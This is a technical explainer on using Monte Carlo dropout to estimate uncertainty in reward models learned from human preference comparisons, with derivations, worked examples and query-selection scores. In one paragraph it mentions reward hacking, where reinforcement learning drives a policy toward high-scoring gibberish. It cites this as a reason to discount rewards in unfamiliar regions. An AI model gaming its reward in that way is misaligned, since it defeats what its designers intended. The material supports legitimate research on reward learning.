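# Monte Carlo dropout as an approximate posterior over rewards learned from preferences

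## Learning a reward from comparisons, and why its uncertainty matters

Monte Carlo dropout is a way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty with little computation. Ordinary dropout switches off random units at every training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its data, and switches them all back on once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching on after training, runs the network many times, and treats variation in the outputs as a sign of uncertainty. Several research groups have applied this to reward models, which are networks that learn to score behaviours or texts from people's choices between pairs of them. The varying scores are then treated as samples from a posterior, meaning the distribution over reward functions that remain plausible given the comparisons. Researchers dispute how well these samples represent the posterior, and judging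 this requires some background on how a network learns a reward from comparisons and how a good posterior over rewards would behave.

### From choices to scores

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Someone has to write the reward function, and for a task like scrambling an egg it is not clear how to do that in terms of a robot's sensor readings. But a person can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a system that learns from such comparisons. The agent practises in a simulator, and from time to time a person sees two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks one or calls a tie. A neural network, the reward model, learns a reward function that fits these choices, and the agent tries to maximise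 it. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, and with 900 the researchers taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write $r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward that the network assigns to what the agent observes and does at step $t$, and $R(A)$ for the sum of those rewards over clip $A$. Then

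$$P(A \succ B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Equal sums give even odds. A difference of 1 gives $A$ a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and a difference of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which adds up over all comparisons

$$-\mu \log P(A \succ B) - (1-\mu) \log P(B \succ A),$$

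where $\mu$ is 1 if the person preferred $A$, 0 if the person preferred $B$, and ½ for a tie. If the network gave $A$ 73 per cent and the person chose $A$, the loss is 0.31; if the person chose $B$, it is 1.31. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people slip at a steady rate even on easy pairs. Work on language models uses the same formula with the score of a whole response in place of the sum over steps, as in *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty.

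The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step raises both sums equally, so the constant cannot be learned from comparisons. (This assumes clips of equal length, as in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for this kind of learning by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021).) *Poolwise* (2026) points out that for language models the constant can even differ between prompts, since each comparison concerns two responses to the same prompt. More generally, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no amount of preference data can separate two reward functions that produce the same preferences. This is often harmless, because the same behaviour is optimal under both functions.

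Comparisons don't determine a reward's additive constant, which matters when measuring uncertainty. Two networks can agree about every comparison and still output scores that lie far apart. *RewardUQ* warns that such drift inflates the standard deviation across networks, and addresses it with a penalty that pulls scores towards zero. The uncertainty of a score difference is a safer measure because the constant cancels.

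### Two ways of being unsure

Suppose a reward model predicts a 60 per cent chance that people will prefer one summary of a news article to another. The model may have trained on thousands of similar pairs on which people really do split 60 to 40, because some like brevity and others detail. Or people may never have labelled a pair like this one, in which case the 60 per cent is little more than an accident of training. A single score for each summary doesn't let us distinguish these cases.

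When people split 60 to 40 on a comparison, the uncertainty is aleatoric. It lies in the labels themselves, so more comparisons would not remove it. Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from a lack of data, as when nobody has labelled anything similar, and the right comparisons would reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with someone who knows no Swahili. They may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about how a coin will land, but a dictionary can resolve only their uncertainty about the word.

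A posterior makes the distinction computable. Let $p$ be the probability that one plausible reward function gives to "the first summary wins". The variance of the label then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{total} = \underbrace{\text{Var}[p]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}},$$

where both the variance and the average run over the posterior. If every plausible reward function gives 0.6, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.24. If half of them give 0.95 and the other half 0.25, the average prediction is still 0.6 and the total is still 0.24, but now slightly more than half of it (0.1225) is epistemic.

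The most direct use for this is choosing which comparisons to ask for. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take over four years of full-time work. Labeling a pair with high epistemic uncertainty should improve the model much more than adding another label to a familiar pair on which people split 60-40. A method that uses only total uncertainty cannot distinguish these cases. Gleave and Irving suspect that this is why such a method did no better than random choice in their experiments, since the label noise in their data was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty.

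Uncertainty also matters after the reward model is finished. Reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards whatever scores highly, including behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons, where a high score may be a mistake. Gleave and Irving point to language models that produced high-scoring gibberish. One response is to reduce rewards in unfamiliar regions, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) does when several value estimates for an action disagree. Uncertainty can also guide the choice between two policies, which are rules the agent uses to pick actions. If one has an estimated total reward of 11 give or take 5, and the other 10 give or take 1, a cautious designer compares the lower ends, 6 and 9, and chooses the second policy. This comparison requires the sizes of the uncertainties to be right, whereas choosing queries requires only that they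 be in the right order.

### A case with a formula

The posterior is easy to write down when the reward is a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, such as a robot's speed and height, and only the weights are unknown. If $d$ is the difference between two clips' summed features and $\theta$ is the vector of weights, the Bradley-Terry probability is $\text{sigmoid}(\theta^\top d)$. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$.

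Even here the exact posterior is not a standard distribution, because a logistic likelihood and a Gaussian prior do not combine into one. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, who study the ranking of school essays by pairwise judgement, draw samples from it instead. The common shortcut is the Laplace approximation: find the most probable weights, then fit a Gaussian whose width matches the curvature of the log-posterior at that peak. As *RewardUQ* sets out for a linear reward, the curvature matrix is

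$$H = \sum_i w_i\, d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad w_i = p_i(1-p_i),$$

with one term for each past comparison, and $p_i$ the predicted probability for that pair. The variance of the reward difference for a new pair is then $d^\top H^{-1} d$.

Each past comparison adds certainty along the direction in which its two clips differed, and none at right angles to it. Take $\lambda = 1$, and let every comparison involve clips that differ by one unit of speed, not at all in height, and have even odds, so that each weight $w_i$ is 0.25. After $n$ comparisons the variance for a pair one unit apart in speed is $1/(1 + n/4)$:

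| Comparisons | Variance, pair differing in speed | Variance, pair differing in height |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.00040 | 1 |

So the variance falls roughly as $1/n$ in directions that the data cover, and stays at its prior value in all others. Any approximate posterior over rewards, including one from dropout, should be judged by whether its variance does the same. Ten times as many comparisons should cut the variance about tenfold in the directions they cover, without changing it elsewhere.

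A pair on which people split 60 to 40 has a weight of 0.24, almost the maximum, so noisy labels on such pairs narrow the posterior nearly as fast as any labels can. Enough of them will place the reward difference close to 0.41, the value that yields 60 per cent, even though the next person's answer is still hard to predict. Labels on pairs where nearly everyone agrees contribute far less. At 99 to 1 the weight is about 0.01, and it takes about 25 such labels to match one from an evenly split pair. *RewardUQ* drops the weights in its experiments to save computation, and $H$ then depends only on which pairs people compared, whatever their answers.

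The posterior should also become Gaussian in the long run, at least for the plain Bradley-Terry model with one unknown score per item. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that this model's posterior concentrates around the true scores and becomes Gaussian as it does so. Their proof allows earlier answers to influence the choice of later pairs, as long as some random exploration continues.

Some data do not reduce epistemic uncertainty, as the height column shows. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, builds an extreme case from two regions and one hidden bit. All the training data come from one region, where labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit, while any label in the other region equals the bit. A million training labels leave the full bit of uncertainty in place, but one label from the other region removes it. Textbooks that define epistemic uncertainty as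 whatever more data will remove therefore omit a condition about where the data come from. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cover too many distinct quantities to be used coherently. For rewards learned from comparisons, the linear formula at least gives epistemic uncertainty one definite meaning.

### Ensembles, the usual substitute

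A deep network has no such formula, because it learns its features along with its weights. There is no fixed $d$, and a comparison between a fast clip and a slow one can change the scores of clips that differ only in height. The Laplace approximation could be applied to all the parameters, but $H$ has a row and a column for each one, which makes about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ entries for the 417-million-parameter reward model that Gleave and Irving trained. Researchers therefore tend to apply it only to the last layer or to a small add-on module. Applying it to the last layer gives the linear case again, with the rest of the network supplying the features, and leaves out uncertainty about whether those features are right. A single Gaussian also describes only the neighbourhood of one solution, while very different parameter settings may fit the same comparisons and disagree on new inputs.

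One way to estimate uncertainty about the reward is to train an ensemble, a group of networks with different random starts, and see where their predictions diverge. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs to get the reward. To choose queries, they drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each network predict the winner of every pair, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this "a crude approximation" and found that on some tasks it performed worse than choosing queries at random. They thought the ideal would be to ask for the comparison with the highest expected value of information, but left that to later work.

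Later results are just as mixed. Gleave and Irving read the 2017 experiments as showing a gain from ensemble-based queries in around three quarters of the tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up with several of the same authors, returned to random queries because the ensemble gave no improvement and slowed the reward model's updates. Lee and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement beat random choice on a simulated four-legged walking task. In Gleave and Irving's tests on text summaries, ensemble-based queries gave no significant gain, and the rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error never exceeded 0.36. They suspect that their networks were too alike because all of them started from the same pre-trained language model.

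If they are right, an ensemble's spread depends on chance differences in how its members trained as well as on how much data they saw. Young proves a version of this for networks that fit a fixed dataset exactly. The variance across such an ensemble is noise left over from the random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale. The yardstick also has an arbitrary scale, the prior variance $1/\lambda$, but this is an explicit assumption that anyone can inspect and change.

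Ensembles are still used, for instance in *UBP2* (2026), a planning method that uses disagreement among reward models to guide exploration. Their drawback is that every extra member is another network to train and store. With dropout, a single trained network can produce any number of different reward functions. Christiano and colleagues already used dropout in every convolutional layer of their Atari reward networks, but only to prevent overfitting.

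## How dropout is turned into samples of a reward function

### Dropout as a training trick

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012. Each time the network processes a training example, every unit in the chosen layers stays on with probability $q$, the keep probability, and otherwise outputs zero. The random choice of which units are off is called a mask. Because any unit may be off, the network cannot rely on a few units that only work in combination. Most software also divides the outputs of the remaining units by $q$ so that the next layer receives the same signal on average.

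Take a reward model whose last layer has two units, with weights 1 and −0.5. Suppose the first unit's output, summed over a clip, is 3 higher for clip $A$ than for clip $B$, and the second unit's is 2 higher. The whole network then puts $R(A) - R(B)$ at $3 - 1 = 2$, which the Bradley-Terry model turns into an 88 per cent chance that $A$ wins. With $q = ½$ there are four equally likely masks, and the surviving terms double:

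| Units left on | $R(A) - R(B)$ | Chance that $A$ wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 98% |
| First only | 6 | 99.8% |
| Second only | −2 | 12% |
| Neither | 0 | 50% |

Monte Carlo dropout treats each row of the table as a separate reward function. The four reward differences average 2, the same as the whole network's answer, with a standard deviation of 3.2, and one of the four functions reverses the preference. The chances in the last column average 65 per cent, so averaging over the four functions gives a much less confident prediction than the whole network's 88 per cent.

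The masks are drawn at random, independently of the data, so it isn't obvious that these four functions have anything to do with a posterior. The argument for treating the functions as posterior samples depends on how the weights were fitted.

### From masks to an approximate posterior

That argument comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2016), who claim in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training a network with dropout and weight decay is already approximate Bayesian inference. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) give the full derivation in an appendix of the same title. They present dropout as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions. They add that the same mathematics describes a Bayesian neural network, and this version is easier to follow.

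A Bayesian neural network treats its weights $\omega$ as unknown and gives each one a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/l^2$. A larger prior length-scale $l$ favors smaller weights, and hence functions that change more slowly, so $l^2$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ in the linear case. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior, which is infeasible to compute for a network of any substantial size. Variational inference approximates it with the closest member of a simple family of distributions.

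Gal and Ghahramani choose a family built from masks. Each layer has a matrix $M$ of fitted weights, with one row for each unit that feeds the layer. A random draw multiplies every row by its own coin flip:

$$W = \text{diag}(z)\, M, \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } q \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-q. \end{cases}$$

Setting a row to zero has the same effect as switching off its unit, so running the network with dropout amounts to drawing weights from this distribution, which we call $Q_M$. A single layer of 64 units allows $2^{64}$ masks, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ different networks. But they all share one matrix $M$, and the search can adjust only $M$ because the designer fixes $q$ in advance.

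The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence from $Q_M$ to the posterior is out of reach, since the posterior itself is. But the following identity holds for any $M$:

$$\log p(\text{data}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q_M}[\log p(\text{data} \mid \omega)] - \text{KL}(Q_M \,\|\, \text{prior})}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \text{KL}(Q_M \,\|\, \text{posterior}).$$

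The left side does not depend on $M$, so any change to $M$ that raises the evidence lower bound lowers the last term by the same amount. The bound involves only the likelihood and the prior. It equals the fit to the data, averaged over masks, minus a divergence from the prior.

The fit is a sum over data points, and each point's term is an average over all possible masks. Gal and Ghahramani estimate each average from a single random mask. Each estimate is very noisy but correct on average, and the noise averages out over the many small steps of gradient descent. Ordinary dropout training does this when it draws one mask per data point, computes the loss and takes a step.

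The divergence from the prior turns into weight decay, the common practice of adding a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. Consider one row of $M$, with entries $m$. Under the prior, the negative log-density of a row $v$ is $l^2\|v\|^2/2$ plus a constant. Under $Q_M$ the row equals $m$ with probability $q$ and zero otherwise, so the average of that quantity is $q\,l^2\|m\|^2/2$. The divergence also involves the entropy of $Q_M$, a measure of how spread out it is. To handle the entropy, Gal and Ghahramani replace the two possible values of the row by two very narrow Gaussians of width $\sigma$. In a wide layer these practically never overlap, so the entropy hardly changes when $M$ does. That leaves

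$$\text{KL}(Q_M \,\|\, \text{prior}) \approx \frac{q\,l^2}{2}\,\|M\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) point out in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that without the narrow Gaussians the divergence is undefined, because $Q_M$ puts all its probability on isolated points to which a Gaussian prior gives probability zero. With them it is finite, but it grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. Gal and Ghahramani stop shrinking $\sigma$ at the computer's rounding precision, where $\log \sigma$ is about −76. Hron and colleagues give a more rigorous justification by proving that the part that grows without limit is the same for every $M$, so it can be subtracted, and that the remainder has the same gradients as the dropout objective.

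However, the remainder is no longer a true divergence, and Hron and colleagues leave open whether minimising it gives a sensible approximation to the posterior. They also note that the repaired objective may be a poor guide for choosing the prior, since it can favour whichever prior best suits the mask family. They suggest this might explain why people who use dropout this way usually have to tune settings such as $l$ on held-out data. The derivation therefore gives dropout training a Bayesian objective, but it doesn't establish how close the best member of this family comes to the posterior.

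### The objective for comparisons

To get a loss in the usual form, flip the sign of the evidence lower bound and divide by the number of data points $N$. The fit becomes an average loss per data point, and the coefficient of the weight-decay penalty becomes

$$c = \frac{q\,l^2}{2N\tau}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the precision (one over the variance) of the noise when the network predicts a continuous quantity. For classification, Gal and Ghahramani set it to 1. A comparison is a classification with two classes, "$A$ wins" and "$B$ wins", whose scores are the two returns. The standard softmax formula turns two scores into the probability $e^{R(A)}/(e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)})$, and this is the Bradley-Terry model. If $A_n$ is the clip that the person preferred in comparison $n$ and $z_n$ is the mask drawn for it, the objective is to minimise

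$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \text{sigmoid}\big(R_{z_n}(A_n) - R_{z_n}(B_n)\big) + \frac{q\,l^2}{2N}\,\|M\|^2.$$

This is the cross-entropy loss for comparisons with dropout masks added, plus weight decay. $N$ is the number of comparisons, not time steps, because the likelihood has one factor per label regardless of clip length.

The formula assumes masks of zeros and ones. If the software divides the surviving outputs by $q$, the stored weights equal $qM$ and their coefficient becomes $l^2/(2qN)$. With $q = ½$ and $l = 1$, this is 0.001 for 1,000 comparisons and 0.0001 for 10,000. Some optimisers multiply the weight-decay setting by an extra ½, so the setting has to be twice as large. The coefficient for biases has no $q$ because the masks don't apply to them. For the usual network layout, the appendix also multiplies the coefficient of each layer after the first by the number of units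 feeding that layer, because the prior there has a correspondingly smaller variance.

The $1/N$ lowers the penalty per comparison as data accumulate, which is necessary because the prior counts only once, while every new comparison adds a factor to the likelihood. A designer who overlooks this and keeps the coefficient at 0.001 while the dataset grows from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons in effect raises $l^2$ from 1 to 10, unintentionally reducing each weight's prior variance from 1 to 0.1.

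### The procedure

1. Train the reward model on the comparisons with the loss above, drawing a fresh mask for each comparison and using it for both clips.
2. After training, leave dropout on. Draw $K$ masks $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and store them.
3. For each mask, score every behaviour of interest. The return of $A$ under mask $k$ is $R_k(A) = \sum_t r_{z_k}(o_t, a_t)$.
4. For each pair, compute the differences $D_k = R_k(A) - R_k(B)$. Their mean $\bar{D}$ is the estimate, and their standard deviation across the $K$ masks is the spread.
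5. If a probability is needed, average $\text{sigmoid}(D_k)$ over the masks. The sigmoid of $\bar{D}$ is overconfident, as the 88 and 65 per cent in the example show.

The procedure doesn't change the trained network, so it also works on a network trained with dropout for other reasons. The $K$ passes can run in parallel. For continuous predictions, Gal and Ghahramani add $1/\tau$ to the variance to account for measurement noise. This term is unnecessary for a return difference because the sigmoid accounts for the noise in people's answers.

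Gal and Ghahramani warn that the resulting uncertainty is not calibrated, because its scale depends on the network's activation function and on the prior. They suggest comparing each spread with those the same network gives on its training data. A spread of 5 is very high if most of those lie between 0.2 and 2, but low if most lie between 10 and 15. Such a relative measure could be enough for choosing which comparisons to request, but not for putting a lower bound on a policy's return.

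### Which layers to mask

The derivation requires dropout before every layer of weights. If some layers have no masks, their weights are single best guesses, and the result mixes Bayesian and ordinary estimation. Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that practitioners seldom put dropout before every layer, because some image-processing networks performed worse that way. They attribute those results to switching the masks off for prediction, and report that averaging predictions over masks does much better on some of the same kinds of network.

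For reward models, researchers have often masked only the last layer. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, did so in a dropout baseline for Atari games, and Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, did so for simulated robots and mazes. The practical attraction is speed. The last layer is linear, so the return of a clip is

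$$R(A) = \sum_t w^\top \phi(s_t) = w^\top \Phi_A, \qquad \Phi_A = \sum_t \phi(s_t),$$

where $\phi(s_t)$ is the vector of unit outputs at step $t$ and $w$ holds the last layer's weights. A single pass through the network gives $\Phi_A$, and every further mask costs one multiplication per unit. If the masks reach deeper layers, each one requires another pass through everything above the first masked layer, for every frame of the clip.

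The drawback of masking only the last layer is that all the samples share the same features. If the network has never learned to detect that a robot is dragging one leg, no last-layer mask can produce a reward function that penalises dragging, and the samples will differ little in how they score a robot that drags its leg relative to one that doesn't. The Laplace approximation has the same limitation when researchers apply it only to the last layer.

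Another shortcut is to add the masks only after training. *BALD-SAM* (2026), a method for choosing where to ask a person for help in outlining objects in images, includes a baseline that keeps the trained weights fixed and applies dropout before the final layer only when choosing a query. A second version also uses dropout during training. Gal and Ghahramani's argument covers only this second version, because it depends on $M$ being the matrix that performs best under random masks. If a network was trained without masks, there is no reason to expect its weights to be near that matrix. Its masked outputs show how its predictions change when parts of the network are removed, but nothing in the derivation links them to a posterior.

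### One mask for one reward function

A reward function scores every behaviour by the same rule, so sampling one requires using the same dropout mask for every time step of a clip and for both clips in a comparison. This is easy to get wrong in code because standard dropout layers draw a new mask for each item in a batch, and a clip usually enters the network as a batch of frames.

With a new mask at each step, the noise averages out over time. Suppose a clip has 100 identical steps, each with a score of 1 that varies across masks with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under a shared mask, all the scores move up or down together, so the return is 100 with a spread of 50. Under independent masks, the variations mostly cancel, and the spread is only $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$. At 10,000 steps, the spread is still half the return with a shared mask, but only half a per cent of it with independent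 masks. Independent masks would therefore make the spread smaller relative to the return for longer clips simply because they are longer.

Independent masks can also overestimate the spread in returns. Suppose a unit outputs +1 during half of the clip and −1 during the other half. With any fixed weight, it contributes nothing to the return, so its contribution is the same under every reward function of this form. Drawing masks independently at each time step still makes that contribution vary between samples.

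Using separate masks for the two clips causes a similar problem. Suppose a unit with weight 1 sums to 10 over clip $A$ and 11 over clip $B$, with $q = ½$. Under a shared mask, the difference has a standard deviation of 1. Under separate masks, the two variances add to $100 + 121 = 221$, for a standard deviation of about 15, although the clips are nearly the same. Even comparing a clip with itself would give an uncertain result. Each comparison would also involve two different reward functions, so a single "sample" could rank $A$ above $B$, $B$ above $C$ and $C$ above $A$, which no reward function can do.

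The same issue arose in recurrent networks, which apply one set of weights to each successive word of a text. The usual practice was to draw new masks at each word and to leave dropout out of the recurrent connections, because noise in them built up and overwhelmed the signal. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that under the Bayesian interpretation one draw from the posterior is one set of weights, so the same units must stay off for the whole text, including in the recurrent connections. Brown and colleagues applied this principle to rewards by drawing one mask per training pair and holding it fixed across every frame of both trajectories.

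Some evidence suggests that stray noise can be harmless, or even useful, in other settings. *BatchBALD* (2019), a method for choosing several images to label at once, holds its masks fixed across images because it uses how their predictions vary together. The paper's experiments with an older method, which scores each image separately, let the masks vary because the added noise usually improved performance. This works for an image classifier because its outputs are never summed over hundreds of steps. A return is such a sum, so the noise changes the size of its spread.

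### The constant, and the number of passes

Designers sometimes want the spread of a single return rather than of a difference between returns, for instance to flag a policy whose value is uncertain. This spread includes variation in the reward's additive constant, which comparisons of equal-length clips cannot determine. If a unit outputs 1 at every step of every clip, for example, its weight only adds a constant to the reward. Dropout masks switch that unit on and off along with the others, which increases the spread of every return but doesn't reflect uncertainty about which behaviour is better.

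The remedy is to pick a reference behaviour and subtract its return, under the same mask, from every other return. Brown and colleagues did this for an ensemble of reward models, subtracting each network's average return for one fixed policy from that network's predictions. With dropout, the spread of $R_k(A) - R_k(\text{reference})$ replaces the spread of $R_k(A)$. The average return over a fixed set of clips can also serve as the reference. For a language model, the reference should be another response to the same prompt, because the constant can differ between prompts. Subtraction removes the constant completely only when the two behaviours have the same length; if one clip is 50 steps longer, 50 copies of the constant remain.

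The number of masks needed depends mostly on how much sampling error is acceptable. If the differences $D_k$ are roughly Gaussian, the relative error of the estimated spread is about $1/\sqrt{2K}$, or 18 per cent with 15 masks, 13 per cent with 30 and 9 per cent with 60. Shin and colleagues tested these three numbers on a simulated hopping robot, using two different rules for choosing comparisons. As the number of masks increased, the trained robot's return rose slightly under one rule, from 1,034 to 1,054 to 1,062. Under the other it went from 1,064 to 1,117 and back to 1,087. With three random seeds per setting, these differences are too small to support using more than their default of 30. Estimates of worst cases need more masks because they depend on only a few of the samples. Brown and colleagues used 50, and the fifth percentile of 50 numbers depends on the lowest two or three.

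More passes give a more precise estimate of how the network varies under masks, but no new information about what people prefer. When the masks affect only the last layer, sampling is unnecessary.

### A closed form for the last layer

Let $d = \Phi_A - \Phi_B$ be the difference between two clips' summed features, and let $w_j$ be the last-layer weight of unit $j$ (not the weight $w_i$ that a comparison had in the linear formula). With one mask shared across both clips, and surviving units divided by $q$, the return difference is

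$$D_z = \sum_j \frac{z_j}{q}\, w_j d_j.$$

Each $z_j$ is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, so it has mean $q$ and variance $q(1-q)$. Dividing by $q$ gives $z_j/q$ a mean of 1 and a variance of $q(1-q)/q^2 = (1-q)/q$. The units drop out independently, so their variances add:

$$\mathbb{E}[D_z] = \sum_j w_j d_j, \qquad \text{Var}[D_z] = \frac{1-q}{q} \sum_j w_j^2 d_j^2.$$

In the two-unit example this gives a mean of 2 and a variance of $9 + 1 = 10$, which matches the standard deviation of 3.2 from the table. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, use the same variance for linear models in general. (Their equation for it has a stray factor of ½ that is absent from the results they build on it.)

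The designer chooses the keep probability $q$ before seeing any comparisons, and that choice directly scales the reported uncertainty. The factor $(1-q)/q$ is 1/9 at $q = 0.9$, 1/4 at $q = 0.8$ and 1 at $q = 0.5$. Gal and Ghahramani used dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and Brown and colleagues used 0.5. For the same weights, a rate of 0.5 gives a spread three times as large as a rate of 0.1. Retraining at a new rate also changes the weights, so the ratio won't be exactly three in practice.

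Wager and colleagues also work out what the masks do to the weights during training. For a logistic loss such as the Bradley-Terry one, averaging over masks is approximately the same as training without masks and adding the penalty

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, \text{Var}[D_z^{(i)}],$$

where $i$ runs over the training comparisons, $p_i$ is the predicted probability without masks and $D_z^{(i)}$ is the masked return difference for that pair. In the two-unit example the penalty comes to 0.52, and the exact increase in average loss is 0.58. The increase is the same whichever clip the person chose. Training with dropout therefore pushes down the spread on the pairs it trains on, most strongly where the prediction is near even odds. The network can reduce the penalty by shrinking its weights or by making more confident predictions. A unit that rarely differs between clips incurs little penalty,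 so it can keep a large weight if it is useful when it does differ.

For a linear reward with a Gaussian prior, by contrast, the approximate posterior variance was $d^\top H^{-1} d$, where $H$ gains a term with every comparison. $H$ also keeps track of which features varied together in the data, whereas the dropout formula treats each unit separately. Suppose that all comparisons so far involved clips one unit of speed apart, that people chose the faster clip 73 per cent of the time, and that the fitted weight on speed is accordingly 1. Each comparison then adds about 0.197 to the entry of $H$ for speed. With a prior variance of 1 and $q = ½$, the variances for a new pair one unit apart in speed are:

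| Comparisons | Linear-Gaussian variance | Last-layer dropout variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.00051 | 1 |

The dropout formula does not include the number of comparisons. Data can affect the variance only through the fitted weights and features, so once those stop changing, further comparisons do not change it.

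## Choosing comparisons with dropout samples

Once an agent has practised for a while, clips of its behaviour are easy to collect, but each comparison takes up a person's time. Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to decide which examples people should label. For a reward model, the designer scores each unlabelled pair of clips by estimating how useful a label would be, then asks people to compare the highest-scoring pairs. Several such scores can be computed from dropout samples, and they can rank the same pairs in opposite orders.

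### The query loop

Shin and colleagues ran a simple version of the loop on recordings of simulated robots. They cut the recordings into short clips and matched clips at random to build a pool of unlabelled pairs. They first trained the reward model on labels for a few random pairs, 5 in a maze task and 50 for a running robot. In each round after that, they scored every pair in the pool, got a label for the best one (or the ten best for the running robot), added it to the training data, and trained the model further. In most of their experiments, a program labelled the pairs in place of a person and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

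The loop starts with random pairs because a model trained on almost no data is unreliable for choosing the next ones. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) noticed that their method sometimes did badly on its first few examples, and they recommend choosing those at random.

Scoring a large pool of pairs takes relatively few network evaluations, because the network scores each clip only once per mask and each return difference then takes one subtraction. A thousand clips are enough to form 499,500 pairs. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) used 150,000 pairs and 100 masks, which makes 15 million return differences per round.

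### Disagreement and predictive entropy

As before, $D_k$ is the return difference between the two clips under mask $k$. Let $p_k = \text{sigmoid}(D_k)$ be the resulting probability that the first clip wins. If $f$ is the fraction of the $K$ masks for which $D_k$ is positive, then

$$\text{disagreement} = f(1-f).$$

This is the variance of a yes-or-no vote. It is zero when all the masks rank the same clip higher and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. Shin and colleagues adapted it from the rule that Christiano and colleagues used for their ensemble. Lee and colleagues use "disagreement" differently, for the variance of the probabilities $p_k$, which is the epistemic part of the total variance. The two definitions can give very different rankings of comparisons.

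Predictive entropy needs no posterior at all. An ordinary run of the network, with every unit on, gives one probability $p$, and the score is

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy is 1 bit at even odds, 0.47 bits at 90 per cent and 0 when the outcome is certain. It measures total uncertainty, so a loop that uses it can keep selecting pairs on which people split evenly.

### Information gain

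What the designer would like to know is how much a label would narrow the posterior over reward functions. Computing this directly means updating the posterior once for each possible answer to each pair, or 300,000 times for a pool of 150,000. Houlsby and colleagues avoid the updates by using a symmetry: the label tells us as much about the reward function, on average, as the reward function would tell us about the label. The second quantity needs only the samples already at hand:

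$$\text{information gain} = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k.$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which sample was the right reward function. Subtracting the second from the first removes the aleatoric part, much as in the variance formula. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), although it does not count the samples' votes.

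Suppose that five masks give these results for two pairs:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Return differences | +0.2, −0.1, +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 | +4, −3, +5, −4, +3 |
| Chance that the first clip wins | 55%, 48%, 57%, 45%, 52% | 98%, 5%, 99%, 2%, 95% |
| Disagreement | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.999 bits | 0.972 bits |
| Average entropy of single predictions | 0.993 bits | 0.174 bits |
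| Information gain | 0.006 bits | 0.80 bits |

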